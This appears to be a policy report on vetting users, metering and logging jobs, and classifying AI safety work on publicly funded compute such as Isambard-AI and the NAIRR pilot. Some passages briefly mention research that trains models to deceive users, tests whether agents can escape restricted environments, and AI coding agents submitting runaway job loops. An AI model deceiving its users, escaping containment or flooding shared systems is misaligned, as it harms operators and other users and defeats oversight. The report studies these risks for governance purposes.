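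Bristol then relies on what the applicant's institution has told it. Under the access terms, the institution guarantees that its answers in any due diligence assessment are accurate, and may send and receive data only from locations that Bristol or UKRI has approved. The institution is "wholly responsible" for complying with British and American export controls, both for the project's results and for the people who get access. Sending controlled software or technical information abroad can count as an export, even when no hardware crosses a border.

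As a result, UKRI relies on the host and the institution, the institution relies on the project lead, and the project lead vouches for the team. Each is better placed than the one before to know the facts. But a project lead who is short of staff has a reason not to check a talented recruit too closely, and everyone above her may accept her answer without checking it.

A ministerial answer from April, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), suggests that much depends on these promises. A member of the House of Lords asked which contracts, monitoring and audits prevent AIRR users from infringing copyright. The minister described formal access agreements, and investigation or suspension where there is evidence or reasonable suspicion of a breach. She didn't mention routine monitoring or audits. Hosts may do more on security than she described, since the question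 was about copyright, but signed terms give them little protection from someone willing to lie.

Sovereign AI puts companies through due diligence before they use AIRR. The unit also invests in start-ups, and investors normally look at ownership, finances and founders, so it may learn more about a company than UKRI does from a form. It doesn't publish its questions or the number of companies that fail, so outsiders can't tell what the checks cover.

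### Subsidy checks

The fourth check is about competition law, because free compute from a government is a subsidy that may harm the recipient's rivals. Businesses applying to the open access call had to supply their project costs and subsidy history, while universities didn't have to give costs. For research, compute can make up at most 70 per cent of a small firm's costs and 60 per cent of a medium-sized firm's. For experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the limits are 45 per cent for small firms and 35 per cent for medium-sized ones.

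An applicant's subsidy history matters because small awards add up. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 lets public bodies give a business up to £315,000 over three financial years with few formalities. A cloud award of £400,000 exceeds that limit alone, which probably explains why BIST planned to use the streamlined route for research and development instead. A start-up with several earlier grants could exceed the limit with a much smaller award.

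UKRI advises applicants who are unsure of their position to take independent legal advice, which may be expensive for a five-person company. If the award goes ahead, the offer letter contains any subsidy notice the law requires. Public bodies must also generally list subsidies above £100,000 in a public database, so this check can lead to a public entry showing who received the compute and roughly how much it was worth, but not who used it.

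Bristol's standard terms ban any commercial use of Isambard-AI and require users to make their results freely available, but the open access call invites industrial research and the early development of AI products. Companies presumably sign different terms or get written exceptions. If they do, an auditor would need each company's own agreement to know what it was allowed to do.

### What cloud firms must know about customers

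Banks have to identify their customers, and the US Commerce Department has considered a similar duty for cloud companies. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the rule in January 2024 in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to Mondaq's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), American cloud providers would have to find out whether each customer was foreign, collect foreign customers' addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and verify their identities. They would also have to make their foreign resellers do the same. If a provider knew that a foreign customer's purchase could let it train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, the provider would have to report the transaction.

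The proposed rule has probably not been finalized. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, classed it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In March 2026, President Trump extended the national emergency that the proposal is named after, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The department could therefore still finish the rule, but cloud companies have no duty to follow a draft.

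In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the aim but argued that the measures would be ineffective. That is a reasonable worry, because a careful criminal can avoid the checks by using somebody else's documents or a provider outside American control, and honest customers would still have to fill in the forms.

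Under the proposal, a British start-up that spent its government compute credits with an American provider would count as a foreign customer, so the provider would have to verify its identity even though BIST had already done so. This would create a second record of the company's identity but no record of the engineers using its account.

A narrower rule did take effect on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. It deals with companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres because export controls stop them from buying the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains the main test. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12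 million units of "total processing performance". This is a measure of chip speed in the export rules. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to get a licence. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers fall under the restriction, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

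Isambard-AI's GPUs are of the same generation as the H100, so a Chinese company would need about 14 per cent of the machine to reach the threshold. No British award to such a company is likely to come close. BIS also expects suppliers to keep evidence of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including who owns the customers, and this could matter more than the threshold. A company selling American chips for AIRR's next machine may therefore ask the host how it vets users, and self-declarations from those users would not be enough.

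The rule's legal basis is open to argument. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing power wasn't an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. BIS had already used licence conditions to cover remote users in a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), which requires exporters of certain chips to China to show that the recipient screens its remote users, and to list any users from eight named countries or with parent companies there.

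### Reviewing hazardous safety research

The checks so far look at people and organisations, but some safety research is risky even when everyone involved is honest. To find out whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network, researchers have to try to get it to do so. Others train a model to deceive its users to test ways of detecting the deception. If the model or its outputs leaked, they could cause the harm the research was meant to prevent.

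British procedures for general-purpose machines don't deal with this well. Reviewers in the open access call scored ethics, but most of them would know nothing about the hazard, and a cautious applicant would leave out the details. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the grant terms behind Isambard-AI, lists AI safety research first among the machine's purposes and requires ethics approval before any work that needs it begins. But the ethics clause covers the project to install and run the supercomputer, and the terms expressly exclude users' individual research projects from that project.

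Some of the research may also break the ordinary rules. Bristol's terms ban malicious software, and BriCS bans any attempt to undermine the security of its facilities. A researcher testing whether an AI agent can escape from a restricted environment could break both rules by accident. Users also can't work above the government's OFFICIAL classification, so tests that rely on secret information about weapons have to run elsewhere.

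BriCS already requires researchers who need to study extremist material to get written permission from a research ethics committee, then notify the director of BriCS, the university's information security team and its Secretary's Office. Hazardous AI research could follow the same procedure. Ethics committees mostly deal with risks to the people taking part in a study, so the committee would need members who understand AI models and computer security, and biology or chemistry where relevant.

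Only some projects should need specialist review. Asking a published model questions from a public test adds little danger, but training a model to be better at cyber-attacks adds a good deal because the improved model is itself hazardous. The application could ask whether the team will remove a model's safeguards, train it towards a dangerous ability or connect it to tools that can act outside the machine. Only teams that answer yes to any of these would go to specialist review, where the committee could set conditions on who may open the files, what the team may publish, and when it must delete the model.

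The weakness is that applicants would answer the question themselves, and a team in a hurry might be tempted to answer no to avoid the review. Limiting the review to about two weeks would reduce that temptation. The host should get the approval number and the conditions, but not the full experimental plan. Its security staff could then recognise an alarming job as authorised without the host keeping another copy of the plan that somebody might steal.

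AISI presumably reviews its own dangerous tests, and it has staff who understand them. A specialist committee could provide similar expertise for university teams using Gateway. Reviewers without that expertise may miss the danger or reject useful work out of anxiety.

### Who pays for strict vetting

Strict checks burden foreign researchers most. The *Conditions of Use* at Pawsey, one of Australia's national supercomputing centres, require all users to give their nationality because of American export rules. Bristol's terms also state that special regulations control use by nationals of certain countries. Nationality is a poor predictor of what somebody will do, but officials can check it quickly, and export-control law may require them to.

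Suppose that a programme has 1,500 users, one in 1,000 of them is a real threat, and a check catches 90 per cent of threats while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of everyone else. These are invented figures, but they show the difficulty:

- real threats caught: 1,500 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 1.35
- innocent people flagged: 1,500 × 0.999 × 0.05 = about 75

The programme would stop or delay about 55 innocent people for every real threat. That may be justified if the threat is the theft of a dangerous model and the delay is 72 hours, but it is hard to justify if the project classifies galaxies and a student loses half of a three-month award. Some of the harm would never be recorded, since a project lead who expects trouble over a student's nationality may leave that student off the team.

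Rules that have little to do with security can exclude early-career researchers. Many are too junior to lead a project under the open access call, and a contract with ten months left may be too short for a twelve-month project. Bristol's terms limit additional accounts to "employees" of the institutions named on the award. Many British doctoral students receive stipends and aren't employees, so a literal reading would exclude the people who do much of the computing. Bristol surely doesn't intend this, and could fix it by changing one sentence.

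Independent researchers have the hardest time passing these checks, and AI safety has a fair number of them, living on grants from charities. They have no university login, no employer to answer for export controls, and often only a personal email address. They should still be checked, because somebody has to be accountable if an account is misused. A university or a recognised safety institute could act as a sponsor, checking the researcher's identity and past work, adding her to an award and accepting responsibility for her, as a project lead already does for a colleague. Small awards for ordinary work could begin after the identity check alone, with the slower checks kept for large allocations and dangerous experiments.

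## Metering jobs and keeping usage logs

The job scheduler on a national machine records the jobs that researchers run. Isambard-AI uses Slurm, an open-source scheduler that the company SchedMD maintains. Slurm queues jobs, assigns each one its GPUs when enough are free, and writes a record when the job ends. BriCS, which operates Isambard-AI, uses these records to charge projects. The records are good evidence of how many GPUs a project occupied and for how long, but much weaker evidence of who was using them or whether the GPUs did any work.

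### From login to balance

Suppose a researcher on an Isambard-AI project wants to train a model on 64 GPUs for 36 hours. BriCS's *How Isambard works* describes most of what happens:

1. She logs in to a login node, a shared computer for editing files and submitting jobs. Work there doesn't draw on her project's balance.
2. She submits a script that gives Slurm the program to run, the number of GPUs and a time limit.
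3. Slurm checks that the project has enough hours left for the job to run for its full time limit. If it doesn't, the job won't start.
4. The job waits until 16 nodes are free, because each node has four GPUs.
5. Slurm starts the job, and releases the nodes when it ends.
6. The charge goes on the project's usage for that month, and BriCS deducts the month's total from the balance.

People who work interactively or in a browser notebook also get their GPUs through Slurm, so they leave the same kind of record. The log is therefore a nearly complete list of what ran on the GPUs.

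BriCS's *Job scheduling* limits each job to 24 hours, partly so that staff can install security patches without killing long runs. The researcher's training run takes longer than that, so her program has to save its progress, stop, and resume in a second job. One training run therefore leaves at least two records, and the number of jobs in a log is a poor guide to the number of experiments.

### An invented record

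The table shows what Slurm might record for the two jobs. The values are invented, but the field names come from SchedMD's manual for `sacct`, the command that displays these records.

| Field | First job | Second job | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| JobID | 5120417 | 5120418 | Slurm's number for the job |
| User | mpatel.evalproj | mpatel.evalproj | The user ID that submitted it |
| Account | evalproj | evalproj | The project that pays |
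| JobName | run7a | run7b | A name the user chose |
| Submit | 5 Oct, 09:12 | 5 Oct, 09:13 | When the job joined the queue |
| Start | 5 Oct, 14:00 | 6 Oct, 15:30 | When it got its nodes |
| End | 6 Oct, 14:00 | 7 Oct, 03:30 | When it released them |
| Elapsed | 24 hours | 12 hours | End minus start |
| AllocTRES | 16 nodes, 64 GPUs, 4,608 CPU cores | The same | The resources that Slurm reserved |
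| State | TIMEOUT | COMPLETED | How the job ended |
| ExitCode | 0:0 | 0:0 | An error code, then any signal that stopped the program |

The run took more than 42 hours from first submission to final result, but the project is charged only for the 36 hours in which it held the GPUs. The first job reached the 24-hour limit as planned, with its progress saved, so an auditor who counted every TIMEOUT as a failure or as waste would misclassify it.

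Slurm also has fields for the command that submitted the job and the folder it ran in. It stores the job's script and software settings only if the operator has turned this on. Operators can edit some fields later, including comments. According to SchedMD, an account's coordinator, usually whoever manages it, can reassign jobs between accounts within her area. This is useful for correcting a job charged to the wrong project, but it means the recorded account isn't always the one the user chose.

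### Working out the charge

The basic formula is:

charge = GPUs reserved × elapsed hours × weighting

Ordinary jobs on Isambard-AI have a weighting of 1:

- first job: 64 × 24 × 1 = 1,536 GPU hours
- second job: 64 × 12 × 1 = 768 GPU hours
- total: 2,304 GPU hours

The project would be charged 2,304 GPU hours even if the GPUs sat idle half the time and did only 1,152 hours of work. IT4Innovations' *Resource Accounting Policy*, which covers the Czech national machines, charges for nodes whenever Slurm has allocated them, including for reservations that nobody uses. The rule is fair because nobody else could have used those GPUs then.

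Some idle time comes from how supercomputers allocate resources. *AI Factories* (Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons et al., 2025) points out that a job gets a fixed set of resources and can't easily grow or shrink, and that inexperienced users tend to ask for too much. If the researcher's program spent its first six hours preparing data, 63 of her 64 GPUs might sit idle, wasting 378 GPU hours. She could avoid most of that waste by preparing the data in a separate one-GPU job.

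BriCS charges for the time a job ran, so if the first job crashed after two hours, the project would be charged 64 × 2 = 128 GPU hours. While the job ran, Slurm would reserve enough credit for all 24 hours. A Gateway project with 10,000 GPU hours could run six such jobs at once, which would reserve 9,216 hours, but a seventh wouldn't start. BriCS warns that a project can hit this limit while its recorded usage is still well within its award.

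BriCS's *Accounting* explains that BriCS works out a job's share of the node's GPUs, CPU cores and memory, and charges for the largest. If a job uses two of a node's four GPUs but all 288 of its CPU cores, BriCS charges for the whole node, or four GPU hours for every hour the job runs. A job that needs no GPU still gets one, and BriCS charges for it. Teams are supposed to use a job to move large amounts of data between projects, so ten hours of copying files would add ten GPU hours to the log.

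Weightings add to the difference between the charge and actual use. Isambard-AI charges 1.5 times the normal rate for a small pool of nodes for interactive work, such as finding bugs. A session at the maximum of 16 GPUs and eight hours would use 16 × 8 = 128 GPU hours, but the project would be charged for 192. Adding up charges would therefore overstate how busy the machine was.

Discoverer's *SLURM GPU billing*, from a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, describes two separate counters that avoid this confusion. Its example project has a limit of 300,000 GPU minutes (5,000 GPU hours) and a separate limit of 19.5 million "billing minutes", which also account for CPU and memory use. The first counter measures GPU time, and the second is for fairness between users. Anyone who mistook the second for GPU time would overstate the project's GPU limit by a factor of 65.

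### What telemetry adds

The invented record would look the same whether the GPUs worked throughout or stood idle for 18 hours, but telemetry can distinguish the two. Slurm can sample processor time, memory, disk traffic and energy while a job runs, and GPU load if the operator sets it up. In *tres_usage_in mapping*, DiDomenico (2025) posted settings to SchedMD's support site that include GPU load and GPU memory, sampled every 50 seconds. At that rate, a 24-hour job would yield 1,728 samples.

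Slurm's job records keep summaries of those samples, such as averages and peaks. In a 24-hour job, an average GPU load of 50 per cent could mean that the GPUs ran at full load for 12 hours and then stopped, perhaps because the program had frozen, or that they ran at half load throughout because data reached them too slowly. Only the full series of samples would show which happened, and storing it takes extra software and disk space.

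According to SchedMD's manual, some systems collect incomplete measurements, and the command prints 0 for any missing value. A zero can therefore mean either that a processor was idle or that its use wasn't measured. An auditor has to find out how the site configured Slurm before accusing a team of waste.

The easiest measure to get is also misleading for AI. University of Exeter RSE's *Tips, Help & Wrap-Up*, a course for new Isambard users, defines utilisation as CPU time used divided by CPU time reserved, with a healthy job close to 1. That works for conventional simulations. But the invented job reserved 4,608 CPU cores because they came with its 64 GPUs. If training kept eight cores busy for each GPU, the ratio would be:

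(64 × 8) ÷ 4,608 = 0.11

By that measure the job wasted 89 per cent of its resources, although its GPUs might have been working at full speed.

Slurm measures energy for a whole node, so if two projects share a node, their energy figures don't show how much each one used. High GPU utilisation shows only that the hardware was working, because a program with a serious mistake can keep a GPU as busy as a good one does.

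### How long the records last

Under its *Data Privacy Policy*, BriCS keeps project and accounting information until two years after the service closes, and other system logs for at most five years. Those logs can include the internet address behind each login, which an investigator would need to tell whether someone ran a job from a stolen account. BriCS may permanently delete users' files 30 days after a project ends.

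Take a job that ran in October 2026 for a project that ended on 31 December, and suppose that Isambard-AI closes at the end of 2031:

| Evidence | Latest date BriCS would keep it |
|---|---|
| Code, data and results on the machine | Possible deletion from 30 January 2027 |
| Login and other system logs | October 2031 |
| Accounting record and project description | End of 2033 |

The code and results would best show what the compute was for, but an auditor may have only a month to ask for them. The accounting record would last about seven years, but by then nobody may remember what a job named "run7a" was. UKRI could require each team to keep its job scripts and a one-page description of its main runs for five years, which would take up almost no storage.

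How long a site keeps job records also depends on how it runs its database. Slurm can automatically delete records past a certain age, such as 12 months, to keep the database manageable, and archiving them first is optional. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* describes how a site can load archived records into a separate server to search them later. If a site deletes records without archiving them, it can't recover them from Slurm.

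Few people can see the records while they exist. Isambard-AI's users can't see other projects' jobs, which BriCS says is to protect confidentiality and prevent bad behaviour between users. Project members can see and download how many hours each of their colleagues used. BriCS passes accounting information to the bodies that allocate time, to funders and to users' home organisations. The University of Bristol also requires users' institutions to help it provide any information about their use that it has to give UKRI. UKRI could therefore obtain detailed logs for AIRR projects, but an outside researcher couldn't.

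The University of Cambridge's *SRCPS Privacy Policy* lists similar data for its research computing service, as well as each person's use of licensed applications. Application use reveals more about the work than the other data, since using licensed chemistry software, for example, suggests that someone is doing chemistry. But most AI research runs on free software, so these records would rarely identify safety projects.

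### Combining usage from several sites

To produce a national total, somebody has to collect usage records from every machine. Britain already has a tool that does part of this, a user management system called SAFE from EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, sends its usage information to SAFE. N8 CIR's *Privacy Notice for Users and Managers of HPC Platform, Bede* shows that Bede, a machine shared by eight northern English universities, uses SAFE too. Bede's usage data also goes to the partner universities, project leads and the research council that funds the machine. AIRR could adopt the same arrangement or build one into its own portal.

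In the US, ACCESS collects usage data from the academic machines it shares. Open XDMoD, free software that grew out of the same national programme, turns scheduler logs from several machines into common reports. NAIRR reportedly shares usage data with funders, usually in aggregate. Totals by provider or by month would help to plan capacity, but nobody could work out the hours used for safety research without knowing which projects the totals included.

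Logs from different sites can't simply be added together, partly because the sites use different units. BriCS counts node hours, and its nodes have four GPUs each, so the invented run appears in the Bristol portal as 576 node hours. New users are often alarmed to see a quarter of the number they expected. Zenith's balances are in GPU hours. If a project used 2,304 GPU hours on each machine, adding 576 to 2,304 without converting units would give 2,880 instead of the correct total of 4,608 GPU hours.

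Jobs that run past the end of a month can also inflate totals. Suppose a 64-GPU job starts at noon on 31 October and runs for 24 hours, using 768 GPU hours in each month. Searches for October's jobs and for November's will both return the full 1,536 GPU hours unless the search uses the option that trims times to the dates requested. Without that option, the two monthly reports would show a total of 3,072 GPU hours for the job, twice what it used.

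Counting people is similarly difficult. One Slurm database can cover several machines, but SchedMD warns that a username must then belong to the same person on all of them. BriCS gives each researcher a separate user ID for each project, so someone on three projects would count as three users, which would hide that one person ran both a safety study and a commercial one. The login address would link the three IDs, but sharing it between sites means sharing personal data, so a national system might use a random identifier for each person instead.

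### Quotas, expiry and unused time

BriCS doesn't want teams to save their hours until the last month, because the machine would be overloaded and many jobs would never start. In its *Resource Management Model*, BriCS therefore expects projects to spread their use evenly, and some awards come with a monthly or quarterly minimum. A team that used 500 GPU hours against a monthly minimum of 1,500 would apparently lose the other 1,000. Any hours left at the end of a project expire.

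Using an allocation evenly suits teams that run experiments steadily, but it is awkward for safety researchers who test models when companies release them. A team with 120,000 GPU hours for a year might want to use 60,000 in the two weeks after a major release. BriCS considers it unfair to others to use a whole year's allocation in one month, and using half of it in two weeks comes close to that. The usage quotas in the UK's 2026 open access call could prevent such a burst entirely. Allowing each team a few announced bursts would solve this, as long as BriCS could limit how many teams took theirs in the same week.

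BriCS can't extend projects or add hours to awards from UKRI, so a team in difficulty has to ask UKRI. BriCS also advises applicants to estimate high, since they can't count on getting more. That is sensible for each team, but it leaves a lot of hours unused. Suppose 100 teams each need 10,000 GPU hours and ask for 13,000:

- awarded: 100 × 13,000 = 1,300,000 GPU hours
- used: 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 GPU hours
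- expired: 300,000 GPU hours, or 23 per cent of the total

Unused awards do harm when UKRI turns away an applicant because it has already promised the hours to teams that won't need them. Those teams haven't wasted anything by leaving hours unused, and the machine doesn't necessarily stand idle, because Slurm gives the GPUs to whoever is next in the queue. With a cloud reservation, by contrast, unused hours are lost to everyone.

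An allocator can make up for unused hours by awarding more than the machine can supply, as airlines do with seats. If teams usually use 80 per cent of their awards, it can award 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 hours for every hour available. But if they use everything one year, the queues will become very long. Cutting unused awards early is safer. NAIRR reportedly allows this too, but a cut based only on the usage log would punish a team that was waiting for a dataset or an ethics approval, so the allocator should first ask why the hours are unused.

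BriCS also fills spare capacity by offering research projects one-off allocations of up to 1,000 node hours (4,000 GPU hours), according to its application site. These are first come, first served and expire after 31 days. The offer doesn't seem to cover UKRI's awards, because BriCS can't add to them. Extending it to small AIRR projects would help teams whose experiments turned out slightly larger than planned.

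### How logs go wrong

Some errors come from the software. If Slurm's database is offline long enough for the backlog to fill up, Slurm starts to drop records. A "runaway" job, which has ended but is still listed as active in the database, inflates usage instead. If the 64-GPU job from the invented record ended after 24 hours but the database missed the ending, a week's usage would appear as 64 × 168 = 10,752 GPU hours instead of the true 1,536. Operators can repair runaway jobs, and Slurm then recalculates past usage. SchedMD notes that usage reports may return nothing until the recalculation finishes. Two people who look up the same month before and after a repair can therefore get different totals.

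Errors that come from users are harder to repair, because the records are accurate as far as they go.

A usage log can't show who was using an account. If a doctoral student uses her supervisor's account for three months, all her hours appear under his name. Signs of sharing would be one member using nearly all of a project's hours, or logins from two cities within minutes of each other. The second sign appears in the login records, which BriCS deletes years before the accounting data.

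One project code can cover several studies. A team with a 10,000-hour award might spend 6,000 hours testing a model for deception and 4,000 making a chatbot more fluent. Both studies draw on one balance, so the log shows 10,000 hours for whatever the application described. In Slurm, the operator can switch on a label called a "workload characterization key", which users attach to each job, and then report hours by label as well as by project. Users choose the labels and operators can change them later, so their accuracy depends on the team's honesty. They would still be much better than nothing for teams that want to keep good records.

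Project leads at Bristol also have limited control over how members use compute hours. Any member can use any amount, since BriCS cannot cap one person's use. A lead can remove a member over how they are using the hours, but that member's running jobs continue until the lead asks BriCS to stop them.

If someone reserves one GPU on Isambard-AI for an eight-hour interactive session, works for one hour and leaves the session open, the project uses up 1 × 8 × 1.5 = 12 GPU hours. The job ends with the state TIMEOUT, just like the successful training run above, so only telemetry would reveal the difference. The sample job listing in the University of Cambridge's *Running Jobs on CSD3* includes an interactive session that ended this way. BriCS limits the waste by ending interactive sessions after 30 minutes unless the user asks for longer, and by allowing each person only one at a time.

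AI coding agents can write job scripts, submit them, read the errors and try again. Slurm records these jobs under the person whose account the agent uses. BriCS's *Using AI agents with Isambard* says agents must not run on login nodes or have a permanent connection to the machine. It tells users to keep the agent on their own computer, review each command it suggests and run it themselves, so a person approves every job if users follow these rules.

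Some agents probably won't load a machine's official instructions. ACIT's *AgenticOps* (2026), a set of slides on the University of Surrey's website, describes users installing their favourite agents on Isambard, and asks whether anyone could make those agents load the instructions and whether users would get round such a rule. In Finland, LUMI's operators accept that people already use agents to manage jobs there. A preview version of LUMI's *AI agent guide* warns that agents may submit jobs in runaway loops or query the Slurm scheduler so often that it slows down for everyone. The operators have temporarily blocked users whose tools overloaded the scheduler. They also treat an outside service starting work on the machine as a form of credential sharing, even if the user invited it.

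The cost of a runaway loop depends on how quickly the jobs fail. Suppose an agent submits an eight-GPU job that crashes after three minutes, then resubmits it 200 times overnight:

8 × 0.05 × 200 = 80 GPU hours

That is less than 1 per cent of a Gateway award. If each attempt ran for an hour before crashing, the 200 attempts would use 1,600 GPU hours, though they would take more than a night unless the agent ran them in parallel. The log would contain a long series of nearly identical failed jobs at regular intervals. But an ordinary script from 2015 could leave the same pattern, and an agent that works well would not leave it.

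LUMI, BriCS and NERSC (an American national computing centre) all hold the user responsible for what an agent does on their machines, but this doesn't help anyone measure how much research is done by agents. Operators could ask users to tag agent-submitted jobs in Slurm's comment field, and most users would have no reason to lie.

### What a standard log contains

A Slurm log normally contains:

- the job's number, and the name that the user gave it
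- the user ID and the project account
- the times at which the job joined the queue, started and ended
- the nodes, GPUs, CPU cores and memory that it reserved
- how the job ended, with any error code
- the command that submitted it and the folder it ran in

If the operator has switched them on, it may also contain GPU load, energy use, the job's script, and users' comments and labels.

It never contains:

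- independent confirmation of what the job was for
- proof that the account's owner submitted the job herself
- the meaning of the results, or whether anybody used them
- whether a run was a planned repeat or a correction of somebody's mistake
- work for the same study on another machine, a commercial cloud or a company's online model

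## Judging whether a project's compute served AI safety

A usage log can show that a project used 40,000 GPU hours, but someone has to decide whether those hours count as safety research. Two careful people can read the same abstract and disagree, often because they define "safety" differently. Anyone who wants a total should therefore choose a definition before labelling any projects.

### A narrow definition and a broad one

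A narrow definition covers alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intended), interpretability, and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping somebody build a weapon. These tests don't make a model safer by themselves, but it would be odd to leave them out because much of AI safety research consists of evaluating risks, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes.

The five aims of the NAIRR pilot's first call, from January 2024, give a much broader definition, adding bias, privacy, accuracy and robustness (resistance to attack) to everything in the narrow one. Dillon (2024) reported in *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals* that the call would stay open until 1 March, with decisions every two weeks until the resources ran out. The NAIRR Pilot introduced its list of aims with "including but not limited to". That wording suits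 a funder looking for good ideas, but it sets no limit on what a labeller could include, so anyone using the list to count safety projects has to treat it as complete.

The narrow definition suits readers who want to know whether governments are using compute to address the risks of very capable systems. They could not tell this from a total that included every attempt to make a medical classifier more accurate. But biased models and models that leak personal data already harm people, which is a good reason to count work on those problems too.

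Safety funders also support work outside the narrow list. Britain's AI Security Institute has funded research on the privacy risks of models that work out where a photograph was taken, and on AI agents in telecoms. NSF set a different boundary in a $10.9 million round of awards, which was for automated systems with precise safety constraints and rigorous tests that unsafe behaviour won't arise in use. That description would easily cover a controller for a self-driving car, but probably not a study of bias in hiring software.

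Every project that fits the narrow definition of AI safety also fits the broad one, so a labeller can use both. She can label each project as narrow safety, broad safety only, not safety, or unclear, and readers can add up the compute under whichever definition they prefer.

### Five NAIRR projects under both definitions

The pilot's first round of awards went to 35 projects, 27 of them on NSF-funded computers, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* describes four of them in a few words each. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* gives similarly short descriptions of the three projects it supports, including one on trustworthy AI for science. The table's labels for the trustworthy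 AI project and FedScoop's four are based only on these descriptions, so the full abstracts could change some of them.

| Project | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Language model safety | Probably yes | Yes |
| Synthetic data for privacy | No | Yes |
| Trustworthy AI for science | Unclear | Probably yes |
| A model for aquatic sciences | No | Only if better accuracy is enough |
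| Identifying agricultural pests with AI | No | Only if better accuracy is enough |

One project counts as safety work under the narrow definition, or two if "trustworthy" means more than reliable. Three count under the broad definition, or all five if the labeller interprets the aim of improving accuracy loosely. It would be sensible to count work on accuracy only when the team is studying accuracy itself, not when it wants an accurate tool for another purpose.

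A funder also can't count every award from a safety-themed call as AI safety work, because projects in the call's secondary fields won compute time too, including the two at the bottom of the table.

### When one run serves safety and capability

Even with a settled definition of AI safety, some training runs serve both safety and capabilities. Training a chatbot on examples of the answers people prefer makes it less likely to ignore an instruction or insult somebody, and also makes it a better product. Nobody can divide the GPU hours between these results, because the same changes to the model produced both. A useful capability can also be dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the knowledge that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help somebody cause harm.

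In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much safety benchmarks overlap with general capability. They used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks (standard tests) to derive the single scale that explained the most variation between models, about 71 per cent. Then they checked whether models that ranked high on this scale also ranked high on safety benchmarks. On about half of the safety benchmarks, scores rose closely with capability. The table gives some of the correlations for chat models, where 100 per cent would mean an identical ranking and a minus sign means that more capable models tended to do worse.

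| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Robustness to deliberately difficult language questions (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Robustness to three kinds of "jailbreak", which get round a model's safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Lack of hazardous biological knowledge (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. They warn that researchers have a reason to do this in grant applications, and researchers applying for compute have the same reason.

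The study's results don't match either definition. The usual benchmarks for alignment, which is central to the narrow definition, mostly track capability, while benchmarks for bias, which only the broad definition includes, had a fairly low correlation with it. However, those alignment benchmarks measure which chatbot answers people like, and a model could do well on them while deceiving its users. The study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

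Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research as work on goals that measurements can separate from general capability. This is a good way to choose benchmarks, but it can mislabel projects. A correlation with capability across 26 models describes the benchmark, and a team can still use that benchmark to develop a method that makes models safer.

Newer work suggests that safety and capability scores are less consistently related. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results for up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. R-Judge scores had a 0.71 correlation with a general-knowledge test when they covered both unsafe and harmless records, but 0.16 when they measured only how often a model correctly judged harmless records to be safe. Two of the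 benchmarks seemed to show a trade-off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A correlation from a few models is therefore weak evidence that a project is capability research.

Some results conflict with the 2024 study. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models deal with human rights in people's lives, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 but slightly lowered the harm score (higher is safer). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, found preliminary evidence that more capable models can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than greater capability alone would predict. Some compute therefore improves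 safety in ways that bigger models alone would not have, so a labeller has to look at how each project used its compute hours.

### Ranking the evidence of purpose

The table ranks four kinds of evidence by how much they reveal about a project's purpose. The more revealing kinds are generally harder to get.

| Rank | Evidence | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code and data used | What the team actually ran | Slow and intrusive to inspect, and hosts may delete it soon after the project |
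| 2 | Published output | The methods and results, open to criticism | Late and selective, with failed work often missing |
| 3 | Declared purpose | What the team planned | Written before the work, by people who wanted the compute |
| 4 | Telemetry | The kind of computing | Almost nothing about the aim |

Code and data come first because it is hard to train a model for one purpose using data collected for another. If a project's declared purpose was testing for deception, but its scripts train a model on customer-service chats and reward satisfied customers, the label should be based on the scripts. Published output ranks above the declaration because other researchers can check it, though a paper may describe only the part of a project that worked.

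The NAIRR pilot's first call required updates of about two paragraphs after one month and three months, and a three-page final report. Comparing the final report with the original abstract would show whether the project's purpose had changed. For example, a team might try to make a model more interpretable, fail, and spend the remaining compute making it faster.

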